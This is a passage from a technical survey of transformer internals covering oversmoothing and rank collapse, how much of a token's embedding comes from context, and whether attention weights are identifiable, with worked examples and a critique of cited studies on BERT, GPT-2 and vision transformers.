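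A single large number shared by all the vectors can raise the cosine between them, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose 767 of the numbers in each vector are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is 28 in every vector. The expected cosine is then about 784/(784 + 767), or 0.51.

Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. When they removed the five largest, the average cosine of random pairs stayed below 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested. These dimensions also determine which pairs count as similar. At BERT's layer 11, removing one dimension reordered the pairs so much that the new cosines explained under 5 percent of the variation in the old ones.

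But these dimensions affect the models' predictions much less than they affect the cosine. Setting them to zero in the last layer barely changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, another language model. In BERT, the gap between their effects on the cosine and on the predictions was smaller.

Subtracting a mean taken over many texts corrects for a dimension that is large and nearly constant, but not for one that is large and varies a lot, as happens in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also divide each dimension by its standard deviation. After this step, the similarities between word vectors agreed with human ratings about as well in the late layers as in the middle ones, or better. The late layers had therefore kept differences in meaning that the rogue dimensions hid.

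Even with the five dimensions removed, the similarity of words within a sentence rose steadily with depth in all the models, including BERT. The words of a sentence therefore seem to grow more alike, but raw cosine similarity is a poor measure of how much.

### How pure attention collapses

Before applying the value matrix, an attention head computes a weighted average of its input embeddings for each token, and these averages are less spread out than the embeddings themselves. If the weights stayed the same from layer to layer, repeated averaging would typically shrink the differences between embeddings by a roughly constant factor per layer.

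Dong and colleagues proved that attention can do this much faster. They considered a network of attention layers alone, with no residual connections and no feed-forward blocks. Let r be the size of the deviations entering a layer and r′ their size on leaving it. Then:

r′ ≤ c · r³, with c = 4βH / √d

H is the number of heads, d is the length of a query or key, and β is a bound on the size of the weight matrices.

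The cube comes from two effects. First, adding the same constant to all of a token's attention scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so its attention weights depend only on the differences between those scores. If all tokens had the same embedding, every row of the attention matrix would be the same. When the embeddings differ slightly, the rows differ only through products of two deviations, one from the query and one from the key. Second, these nearly identical rows average embeddings that themselves differ only slightly, which contributes the third factor.

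If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. After L layers, the starting value is raised to the power 3^L, which is why Dong and colleagues call the collapse doubly exponential. Their proof covers only cases where the weights or the initial deviations are small enough, but the collapse occurred much more widely in their experiments.

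### What slows it down

**Residual connections** make the biggest difference. Dong and colleagues write the network's output as a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or skips the layer. One path skips every layer and so delivers the input unchanged, including the differences between tokens. The paper shows that infinitely many settings of the weights preserve these differences at any depth. The simplest sets all value matrices to zero, which does not give a useful network. The result therefore proves that residual connections can prevent collapse, not that they always will.

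Dong and colleagues also trained small models on three toy tasks, such as sorting letters, and then computed the answers using only paths of a single length. Paths through one attention layer scored well above chance, while long paths scored little better than chance. At least in these models, accuracy came mostly from paths that did little averaging.

Feed-forward blocks can stretch small differences between embeddings. The bound multiplies c by the largest factor by which a block can stretch a difference, so it allows slower collapse when that factor is larger.

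**Layer normalisation** is a matter of dispute. Dong and colleagues argue that it plays no role, since shifting and rescaling cannot restore lost rank. Shi and colleagues derive a bound for a whole BERT layer in which it does:

D(H′) ≤ v · D(H), with v = (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · h · s) / (σ₁σ₂)

Here s is the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector, h is the number of heads, and λ is zero when all tokens have the same attention weights. The symbols σ₁ and σ₂ now stand for the smallest standard deviations that the layer's two normalisations divide by. If these deviations are large enough to make v less than 1, the tokens move closer together.

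Adding the mean, m, shows how both sides can be right. It lengthens the embeddings, and normalisation then shrinks them along with their deviations from the mean, but the ordinary rank stays at 50.

Shi and colleagues tested the condition in the last layer of fine-tuned BERT models by treating s as negligible and checking whether σ₁σ₂ exceeded 1. It did for every example in a sentence-similarity dataset and for some examples in two others. But leaving out s removes the terms that raise v, and the formula multiplies s by the number of heads, 12, so the test does not establish that v was below 1.

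**Masks** restrict which tokens can mix. Dong and colleagues expect random sparse attention patterns to slow the collapse. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised single-head network with a decoder's causal mask, normalisation and no feed-forward blocks. Under certain conditions on the value matrices, its tokens converge to two opposite points rather than one.

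Effective rank would show this as complete collapse, but the mean cosine would not. In a long text with a share p of the tokens at one point and the rest at the other, the mean cosine is about (2p − 1)², which is zero for an even split. Even with the mask, each token's embedding shows only which of the two points it went to.

### Random weights and failed training runs

Many of the starkest results concern untrained networks. According to Dovonon and colleagues, Noci and colleagues found in 2022 that tokens collapse even with residual connections, unless those connections are scaled appropriately. Token correlation comes from this line of work. Its average over random weights describes a typical network at the start of training, and training may move the weights far from their initial values.

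Training can also cause a collapse. Trochelmann and colleagues used a high learning rate to train a 12-layer decoder that, like BERT, normalises after each residual addition. Early in the run, the embeddings grew much larger and their mean cosine similarity approached 1, and training then failed. Multiplying the output of each attention and feed-forward block by 1/24 before adding it to the old embedding reversed the collapse. The experiment explains why some training runs fail, but it provides little evidence about finished encoders, because a model that collapses like this never becomes usable.

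Dong and colleagues tested BERT, XLNet and ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) before and after training. Removing the residual connections led to rapid collapse in both cases. This is a harsh test for the trained models because their feed-forward blocks receive inputs unlike those in training. Dong and colleagues expect that retraining without the connections would slow the collapse.

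### Trained models

Trained models with their residual connections in place vary a good deal in how alike their embeddings become. Shi and colleagues ran 12-layer models fine-tuned for question answering on short biographies. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a 24-layer GPT-2 on encyclopedia text. Dovonon and colleagues examined several vision transformers and a BERT trained on a small computing budget. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, trained their own vision transformer as a baseline.

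| Study | Trained model | Likeness of tokens within one input |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | RoBERTa, ALBERT | Mean cosine above 0.90 in the last layer |
| Shi and colleagues | BERT | Low at the input, high in the last layer |
| Dovonon and colleagues | Small-budget BERT | Alternately rises and falls with depth |
| Masumura and Taki | GPT-2 Medium | Most common cosine is 1 at layers 12 and 24 |
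| Dovonon and colleagues | Four ImageNet models | Mostly rises with depth |
| Dovonon and colleagues | Small CIFAR model | Falls with depth |
| Zhang and Papyan | ImageNet baseline, 12 heads | Stays low at every layer |

The high values for language models are all raw cosines. In the last layer of RoBERTa, two dimensions account for more than 90 percent of the cosine between random words, so a value of 0.90 within a text may come more from those dimensions than from any mixing of that text. The same caution applies to GPT-2, although Masumura and Taki lowered its cosines by carrying attention scores from one layer to the next, and its predictions also improved.

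Shi and colleagues regard the similarity as harmful. In an ALBERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, both the mean cosine and the error rate were lowest at layer 10 and rose over the last two layers. A 24-layer BERT did no better than a 12-layer one. When they let each token combine its embeddings from all layers for the final output, the cosine fell and BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 83.8 to 85.1. This gain is consistent with harm from oversmoothing, but we can't conclude that reducing similarity caused it, because the change also gives the output direct access to the earlier layers, which may help for other reasons.

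*Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) separated the differences between image tokens from the tokens' shared mean and measured them directly. The differences shrank with depth, more slowly in the early layers, where patches attend mostly to their neighbours. Adding random noise to the quarter of the tokens that contributed most to the differences reduced accuracy more than adding it to the quarter that contributed least, so the model was still using the differences that remained.

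Dovonon and colleagues found that effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer ImageNet models and fell further in the deeper ones. Most encoders that people study have 12 layers, so the theorems about unlimited depth may describe a state these models never approach.

### Is oversmoothing inevitable?

Earlier theoretical work had argued that vision transformers keep losing the differences between tokens as they get deeper, even with residual connections. Dovonon and colleagues dispute this. They analyse a simplified network that uses the same attention matrix A and the same weights W in every layer, where W combines the value and output matrices:

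X ← X + A X W

One can split the embeddings into components that each layer multiplies by 1 + a · w, where a and w are the component's eigenvalues under A and W. The part that all tokens share has a = 1, because averaging identical vectors changes nothing. Components in which the tokens differ have smaller values of a.

The effect depends largely on the sign of w. Adding the mean corresponds to w = 1, with a = 0 for the differences, so the shared part doubles and the differences stay the same. With w = −0.5, the layer would subtract half the mean, turning m + d into 0.5m + d. In the 50-token example, this would lower the mean cosine from 0.49 to 0.18, so attention can make tokens less alike even though all its weights are positive.

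Without the residual connection, the factor is a · w. The shared part always has the largest factor, so the tokens converge, which agrees with Dong and colleagues. With the residual connection, a pattern of differences between tokens can have the largest factor instead. The tokens then end up at different points along one line, so the effective rank falls toward 1 but the cosine does not approach 1. If several components tie for the largest factor, the effective rank can also stay above 1.

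The analysis cannot predict how alike BERT's tokens will be, because it leaves out feed-forward blocks and normalisation and lets depth go to infinity, while BERT has twelve layers with different weights. It does refute the claim that attention with residual connections always smooths token embeddings, and the CIFAR model shows that a trained transformer can do the opposite.

### When smoothing helps

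Whether similar embeddings are a problem depends on the task. Zhang and Papyan replaced some ordinary attention heads with Laplacian heads. A Laplacian head passes on the difference between a token and the average that an ordinary head would compute for it, so it can directly change how spread out the tokens are. The learned output weights determine whether it increases or reduces the spread.

In image classifiers, training made the embeddings more alike. Their mean cosine rose more steeply with depth in models with more Laplacian heads. Accuracy also rose, from 81.45 to 82.73 percent on ImageNet with three of the twelve heads replaced by Laplacian ones, and from 75.12 to 77.04 percent on the smaller CIFAR-100 with all twelve replaced.

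This makes sense for classification, because every patch of a dog picture has the same label. As tokens within a picture moved closer together, pictures of different classes moved apart relative to the total spread.

A language model predicts a separate next word at each position, so a complete collapse of the embeddings would ruin its predictions. Zhang and Papyan found a milder effect in language models. The embeddings of a text occupied fewer directions, and those with different next words became easier to separate. Prediction improved slightly in models of up to 1.45 billion parameters.

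They trained all these models from scratch, and the new heads may help for reasons other than smoothing. More smoothing was also not always better. On ImageNet, replacing all twelve heads gave 82.32 percent, less than replacing three.

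## Context mixing: how much of an embedding comes from its own word

A linear map can recover 93 percent of BERT's input words from the last layer, but this doesn't measure how much of each vector comes from the word. Suppose a layer shrinks the vector for "bank" to a tenth of its length and stores it in one set of directions, while storing context at full length in other directions. The word then makes up 1 percent of the embedding's squared length. A linear map that discards the context and multiplies the rest by ten recovers the word's vector exactly. Recovery becomes difficult only if context varies in the same directions as the word.

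Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, found that the input embedding becomes a small part of BERT's embeddings. They split each embedding into four vectors that add up to it exactly: the input embedding as carried forward by the residual connections, everything attention has added, everything the feed-forward blocks have added, and constant terms. Each vector's share is its dot product with the full embedding, divided by the full embedding's squared length, so the four shares sum to 1. On transcripts of the European Parliament, the input's share fell to 0.045 at the last layer. Attention's share did not average above 0.3 at any layer.

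The 0.045 figure understates the word's influence, because the other parts of the embedding also depend on the word. For example, each token attends to itself, and the feed-forward blocks process the whole embedding. Measuring context mixing therefore requires tracing each word's influence through the network.

### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues did this with gradients, in a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. It estimates how far an embedding would move if one input embedding changed very slightly. The share of input word i in the embedding at position j after layer l is:

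cⱼᵢ = ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xₖ‖

The shares of all input tokens sum to 1, and cⱼⱼ is the share from the token's own word. The table gives the results for BERT-base on the paraphrase pairs also used to test recovery.

| After layer | Median share of the own word | Tokens to which another word contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

An average text has 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7 percent. Even at the last layer, a token's own word typically contributes about six times that. For 30 percent of tokens at that layer, another word contributes more than the token's own, yet the trained map fails on only 7 percent. It therefore recovers at least 23 percent of tokens even though another word contributes more to their embeddings.

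Embeddings of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep more of their own word than those of determiners, prepositions and pronouns. Most of the context comes from nearby words at every depth, although distant words gain influence in later layers. In one pair of sentences about a company's growth strategy, the embedding of "fit" draws mainly on neighbouring words in early layers. In later layers it draws on the verb's object, "strategy", and on the matching word in the second sentence. Such repetition can't be the main reason tokens are outweighed, because the number of outweighed tokens was slightly higher on a dataset of single sentences. It could still inflate the number, since a second copy of a word counts as a different token.

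Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, tested the method inside single attention heads, where attention weights show exactly how the head combines its inputs. They computed the gradients of each head's output with respect to its input embeddings and compared the resulting shares with the attention weights. The correlation exceeded 0.85 in 90 percent of heads.

This is a weak test because, if the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for each token is its weight multiplied by the same matrix, so the shares must equal the weights. The two can differ only because the input also affects the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) also object, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, that gradients ignore the size of the input vectors, and this test can't address that objection. Suppose an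 output is 0.1a + b, where a has length 20 and b has length 1. By gradient, a has a share of 9 percent, but the vector it contributes has length 2, twice the length of b.

### Measuring the vectors themselves

Kobayashi and colleagues analyse the first half of a BERT layer, which consists of attention, the residual connection and normalisation. They measure the length of the vector that each token contributes to the output. Once the attention weights and the standard deviation used in normalisation are known, every step is linear, so the output is exactly the sum of one vector per token, plus a constant.

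They add up the vectors from all other tokens to get a context part. The own part combines what the token takes from itself through attention with what the residual connection carries forward. The mixing ratio is:

r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)

On 992 encyclopedia passages, the average ratio depended heavily on which components they included.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
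|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors from attention | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection has the largest effect on how much of an embedding comes from its own word, because it carries much longer vectors than attention produces. Attention's vectors are short because BERT's value and output matrices tend to shrink their inputs, and heads often give high weights to tokens with short value vectors. Normalisation then reduces attention's contribution further, because its learned scale shrinks some dimensions more than others.

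Mixing was generally higher in early layers than in late ones. Blank tokens, whose words BERT has to predict, were an exception. In the middle and later layers, they took in more context than tokens overall, with a mixing ratio of 19 to 30 percent compared with 15 to 20 percent. In BERT-base, frequent words also mixed in more context than rare ones, which fits the gradient results for determiners and prepositions. Smaller versions of BERT did not show this pattern.

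Some recent measures still use only the attention weights. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines a "Mixing Score" as the average entropy of the weights divided by its maximum. A head that attends evenly to all tokens gets the highest score, even if its output is tiny compared with the residual connection's. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) shows, for a single attention step, that residual connections and value matrices can counteract mixing even when attention is uniform.

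Vector lengths also leave out direction. If two tokens contribute 1.5 and −0.5 along the same line, the output is 1, and the second token has reduced it. By length, the tokens have shares of 75 and 25 percent. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, give them shares of 150 and −50 percent instead. With o for the output of attention, a for the weight and v for the value vector after the output matrix, a token's contribution is:

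c = a · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v)

This is the same normalised dot product that Mickus and colleagues used, applied to tokens rather than components. Cunningham and Cirone tested it on four decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of selected tokens to zero. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution weights harmed prediction more than removing those with the highest attention weights or vector lengths, and removing those with the lowest contribution weights harmed it less.

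Their main test left out attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks help deep decoders by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. Contribution weights describe only what attention adds, so they don't measure how much of the full embedding comes from context.

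### What feed-forward blocks change

Feed-forward blocks can't bring in information from other tokens, but they can amplify or suppress what attention has already mixed in. Kobayashi and colleagues left these blocks out in 2021 because their non-linear function prevents a simple split of the output into one vector per token. For example, the function might leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1, applying it to their sum gives 2, but applying it to each contribution and adding the results gives 3.

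*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) solves this with integrated gradients. The method increases all contributions together from zero to their actual values and adds up each one's effect along the way. In the example it assigns 3 and −1, which add up to the correct output. This makes the split consistent, but it doesn't prove that the parts match what the model uses.

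They then compared maps of how much each token contributes to every other token, before and after each component. They measured each change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network alone changed the maps by 0.21 on average, with the largest changes in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. For the input "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a blank token, the network in layer 12 amplified the contribution of "Tokyo" to the blank.

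The residual connection and normalisation that follow undo most of these changes. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output. Normalisation also shrinks the few dimensions in which that output is unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1 percent of dimensions that normalisation scales down most, the network's average effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09. The residual connection cancelled less of the change in layers 10 and 11, so late feed-forward blocks may still affect how much context contributes. Rank correlations can't measure the size of this effect, because they compare only the order of the contributions.

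### Value Zeroing

Another way to find out whether a token matters is to remove its contribution and see what changes. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, do this one layer at a time. To measure how much token i depends on token j, they set the value vector of j to zero in every head and leave the attention weights as they were. They run the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, and take the cosine distance between the new and the original embedding of i:

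Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(eᵢ without j, eᵢ)

Value Zeroing has the same effect on token i as setting its attention weights on token j to zero without renormalising. The other tokens keep their weights, whereas masking would increase them. Its scores therefore directly measure the local effect of a small attention edit.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly in 96 percent of cases, so it must have used these determining words. Across all layers, Value Zeroing gave these words a larger share of the total score than the other mixing measures did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 method seemed to show that BERT could not use these words at all.

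They also trained a classifier at each layer to tell from the blank token's embedding whether the deciding word was singular or plural. The classifier tended to do better at layers where Value Zeroing gave that word a higher score, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for BERT and 0.64 after fine-tuning. The correlations for the 2021 method were 0.12 and 0.17. Gradient methods gave strongly negative correlations, but those methods measured each layer's effect on BERT's final prediction, so the result does not apply directly to Hidden Token Attribution.

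A more general problem with the classifier test is that its accuracy depends on everything the embedding has accumulated so far, while Value Zeroing measures what one layer adds. A classifier could therefore be very accurate at a layer that adds nothing. It is better to compare Value Zeroing with the increase in accuracy from one layer to the next. In the fine-tuned model, accuracy jumped at layers 4 and 9, the same layers where Value Zeroing showed greater reliance on the deciding word.

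In a third test, they deleted input words one at a time and measured how much BERT's confidence in the correct answer fell. Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, predicted these drops better than any other method. The correlations were only 0.26 and 0.31, so the scores are a rough guide to which words affect the final prediction.

### Little mixing per layer, much in total

An average mixing ratio of 18.8 percent seems hard to reconcile with a last layer in which only 10.7 percent of an embedding comes from its own word, partly because the two figures have different starting points. Hidden Token Attribution traces an embedding back to the input words, while the mixing ratio compares a layer's output with the embedding that entered that layer. As Mohebbi and colleagues point out, the residual connection carries forward an embedding that already contains context from earlier layers,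 and the ratio counts all of it as the token's own.

Small amounts of mixing compound across layers. If each layer kept 81.2 percent of the previous embedding and the rest contained nothing of the original word, the word's share would be 29 percent after six layers and 8 percent after twelve. The twelve-layer figure is close to the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues found.

But accumulation can't explain the difference at the first layer, where the incoming embedding contains no context yet. After this layer, the gradient method attributes 69 percent of a typical embedding to other words, while the highest mixing ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues found for any token in any layer of BERT-base was 61 percent.

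The difference in formulas could explain much of this gap. Hidden Token Attribution measures the size of each context word's effect separately, then adds up the sizes. The mixing ratio adds up the vectors first, then measures the length of the sum, so contributions in different directions partly cancel out. Suppose the 57 other words in a 58-token text have effects of size 1 in unrelated directions. Their sizes add up to 57, but their vector sum has a length of only about √57, or 7.5. If the token's own word has a 30.6 percent share by the first method, its effect has a size of about 25. The context share by the second method would then be 7.5/(7.5 + 25), or 23 percent.

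This is only an illustration, because real contributions are unequal and related to each other. Unlike the mixing ratio, the gradient method includes the feed-forward block and each word's effect on the attention weights. Neither figure is a definitive measure of how much context an embedding contains.

In measurements on a decoder, context also outweighs the original word, but the figures are less extreme. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split GPT-2 Medium's embeddings into the original token vector and a contextual part. The token vector's length stayed at about 3.1, while the contextual part grew from 6.3 in an early layer to 9.7 near the top, so the token's share by length fell from 33 to 24 percent. The two parts also pointed in somewhat opposite directions (cosine about −0.35), which suggests that the network partly overwrites the original word.

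### Attending to a position is not attending to a word

An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to every other position. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "river" is a mixture of "river" and other words, so a weight of 0.40 on that position in a later layer applies to the whole mixture.

If cₖⱼ is the share of word j in the embedding at position k, a rough estimate of how much weight token i gives to word j is:

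wᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ cₖⱼ

This example uses the weights from the earlier one, in which a head updates "bank" in "The river bank flooded". It assumes that each embedding comes 40 percent from its own word and 20 percent from each of the other three. The table shows the weights on positions and on words, before and after masking the position of "river".

| | The | river | bank | flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
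| Position, unedited | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Word, unedited | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Position, "river" masked | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Word, "river" masked | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The weights on words are much more even than the weights on positions. Masking reduces the weight on the position of "river" to zero, but the word itself still has a weight of 0.20 because the other three positions already contain some of it.

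Pascual and colleagues measured this difference in BERT by comparing each head's attention weights with the contributions of the input words to its output. The correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. For instance, words from all over the text contributed to the output of heads that attended mainly to [SEP], because the [SEP] embedding already contained information from those words. Because these contributions always sum to 1, they don't indicate whether such a head's output is large enough to matter.

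A head may also read mainly the part of an embedding that comes from its own word. *Through the Looking Glass* estimates how much of the variation in what attention reads at a position comes from the token there rather than its context. In a 12-layer language model, the token accounted for 61 to 98 percent of this variation above the first layer. What attention reads can therefore depend mostly on the word even when much of the embedding comes from context. The rough formula above does not account for this because it assumes that a head reads every part of an embedding equally.

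A word can also affect the output through positions other than its own. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the decoder Qwen3-8B short texts containing a name and asked for the name. They then stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, while the position producing the answer could still attend to everything. The name's own embedding stayed the same, because later tokens can't change it in a decoder, but almost half the time the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

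In two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or none. In these prompts, the edit had also reduced the answering position's attention to the name in late layers, and restoring that attention fixed almost all of these answers. He and colleagues conclude that the other tokens mostly guide attention towards the name and rarely store the name themselves. Letting the other tokens attend to the name in just two early layers made exact copying much more successful.

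## Attention identifiability: different weights, same output

An attention head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose each of a head's value vectors contains one number, and a text has three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the head's output is 0.2 · 0 + 0.6 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 1. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the output is also 1, so someone who knew only the values and the output could not tell which weights the head had used.

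Brunner and colleagues proved that in long texts, different attention weights can always produce the same output, so the weights there are not identifiable. Of the four meanings of "identifiable", this one is the most directly relevant to editing, since an edit replaces one set of weights with another. It concerns the weights that a head computes for one text. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) instead studies which of an attention network's learned parameters are identifiable.

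### The null-space proof

Let E hold the n embeddings of a text as its rows, W the head's value matrix, and H the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to this head. Their product has one row per token, which is the vector the token would contribute if it received all the weight:

T = E W H

With the attention weights in a matrix A, the head's output is A T.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. W and H have a rank of at most 64, because a value vector in BERT has 64 numbers. A product cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so:

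rank(T) ≤ min(n, 64)

In a text of 100 tokens, T has 100 rows, of which at most 64 are independent. Some combinations of rows must therefore cancel out. These combinations form the left null space of T, which contains every list x of n numbers for which x T = 0. It has n − rank(T) dimensions, so at least n − 64. Adding any such x to a token's weights a leaves the output unchanged:

(a + x) T = a T + x T = a T

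But a + x may not be a valid set of attention weights, which must sum to one and cannot be negative. The sum stays at one if the numbers in x add up to zero, so Brunner and colleagues add a column of ones to T and require the product of x and this larger matrix to be zero. The extra column raises the rank by at most 1, which leaves a null space of at least n − 65 dimensions, so a nonzero x exists for every text of 66 tokens or more.

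The softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so adding a small enough multiple λx keeps all the weights positive. The largest λ that avoids negative weights is the smallest value of aᵢ / |xᵢ| among the tokens for which xᵢ is negative.

In the three-token example, x = (1, −2, 1) meets both requirements, since its numbers add up to zero and 1 · 0 − 2 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 0. Starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), one can add up to 0.3x, which gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), or subtract up to 0.2x, which gives (0, 1, 0). The infinitely many weights in between also give an output of 1. The range is much smaller when a head concentrates on one token. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), one can add at most 0.005x or subtract at most 0.01x.

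### Length and head size, not depth

The proof is the same for every layer. BERT-base has value vectors of 64 numbers in all 12 layers, so a 300-token text has alternative weights in each of them. BERT-large has 24 layers, but its heads are also of size 64, so the threshold is the same. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the weights are identifiable as long as the rows of T are linearly independent.

Depth could still matter indirectly, through that last condition. If all embeddings of a text were identical, T would have a rank of 1 and any weights would give the same output, even in a short text. Embeddings that are only similar do not produce such an exact null space. Depth may also change which tokens matter. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) found that in vision transformers, the columns of the attention matrix, each holding the weights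 one token receives, become more unequal in importance with depth.

The proof also concerns weight changes chosen so that their effects on the output cancel out, while ordinary edits are chosen for other reasons. In the example, masking the middle token gives weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and leaves the output at 1, but only because the middle token's value happens to equal the output. Masking the first token gives weights of (0, 0.75, 0.25) and raises the output to 1.25.

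Masking one token, or adding a bias to its score, moves the output along the line through the old output and that token's value vector. The output stays the same only if it already equals that value vector, which is very unlikely in 64 dimensions. Edits to several tokens can cancel out, but rarely do by accident. In a 128-token text, the changes that keep the sum of the weights at one form a 127-dimensional space. Those that also leave the output unchanged form the null space, which typically has 63 dimensions. A randomly chosen change has zero probability of lying entirely in the null space, though its effect on the output may still be small.

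### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as a head's raw attention weights minus their projection onto the left null space of T, which is the part that cannot affect the head's output. Any two sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention. In the example, the effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4). These weights still give 0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 2 = 1, but they add up to only 0.6, and effective attention can have negative weights in other cases.

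Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on encyclopedia passages of up to 128 tokens. It was identical to raw attention in passages with fewer than 64 tokens, but in longer passages the correlation between the two fell as length increased. Raw attention peaks on [SEP] in the middle layers and on full stops and commas in layers 10 to 12. Both peaks disappear in effective attention, so BERT's output does not depend on them.

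They also examined one head in layer 4, for a passage about the children of military families. The weights on [CLS] and [SEP] vanished, and the largest weight between distant words now linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. They warned against drawing conclusions from a single example. Sun and Marasović (2021) followed up in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* with BERT models fine-tuned for five tasks. In the last layer, the attention of [CLS] to [SEP] was no longer dominant in most tasks, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained weight. But [CLS] received about as much effective attention as raw attention.

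To compare many heads at once, Sun and Marasović used a classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues had trained in 2019 to recognise patterns in attention maps, such as the vertical stripes that appear when most tokens attend to the same few. On paraphrase pairs, the share of maps with such stripes fell from 47 to 17 percent. This drop is surprisingly large because the pairs average 58 tokens, and the two kinds of attention should be identical in texts of up to 64 tokens. The calculation may have included the blank padding that extends each text to 128 positions, which would explain part of the drop.

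Effective attention is therefore a poor measure of a token's contribution in short texts. In a 50-token text, it leaves a high weight on [SEP] unchanged even if the token adds almost nothing to the embedding. The vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measure would show how little the token adds.

Sun and Marasović also compared attention before and after fine-tuning, and found that both raw and effective weights changed most in the last two layers. The changes in these layers were therefore not confined to the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, although fine-tuning also changes the value vectors used to calculate effective attention.

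### Keeping the weights a probability distribution

Weights that are negative or do not sum to one are hard to read as shares of attention. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes "efficient" attention, which removes only the part of the weights in the smaller null space, where the entries of each vector sum to zero, so the result always sums to one. Brunner and colleagues had considered much the same idea but were unsure how to interpret it. The table compares the two projections in the three-token example.

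| Weights | Value 0 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective attention of both | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Efficient attention of both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a true probability distribution. The three-token example refutes this. For raw weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), efficient attention is about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). These weights sum to one and give the correct output of 0.03, but the last one is negative. The proof covers two tokens and extends the result to longer texts by induction. The induction fails because, with three tokens, the first two weights no longer sum to one.

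Naim and Asher replaced raw attention with efficient attention in simple text classifiers. The predictions should have been identical, but they differed by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square). Naim and Asher attribute this difference to approximation errors, though it is large for rounding alone.

### Which weights can a head produce?

The null-space proof leaves out how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that an alternative set of weights should count only if the head could have produced it. The matrix of attention scores is a product of queries and keys with 64 numbers each, so its rank is at most 64.

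Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder on film reviews and sampled reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. For each one, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights that met the conditions of the original proof. Every set required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. They conclude that attention is more identifiable than the proof suggests, though still not always unique.

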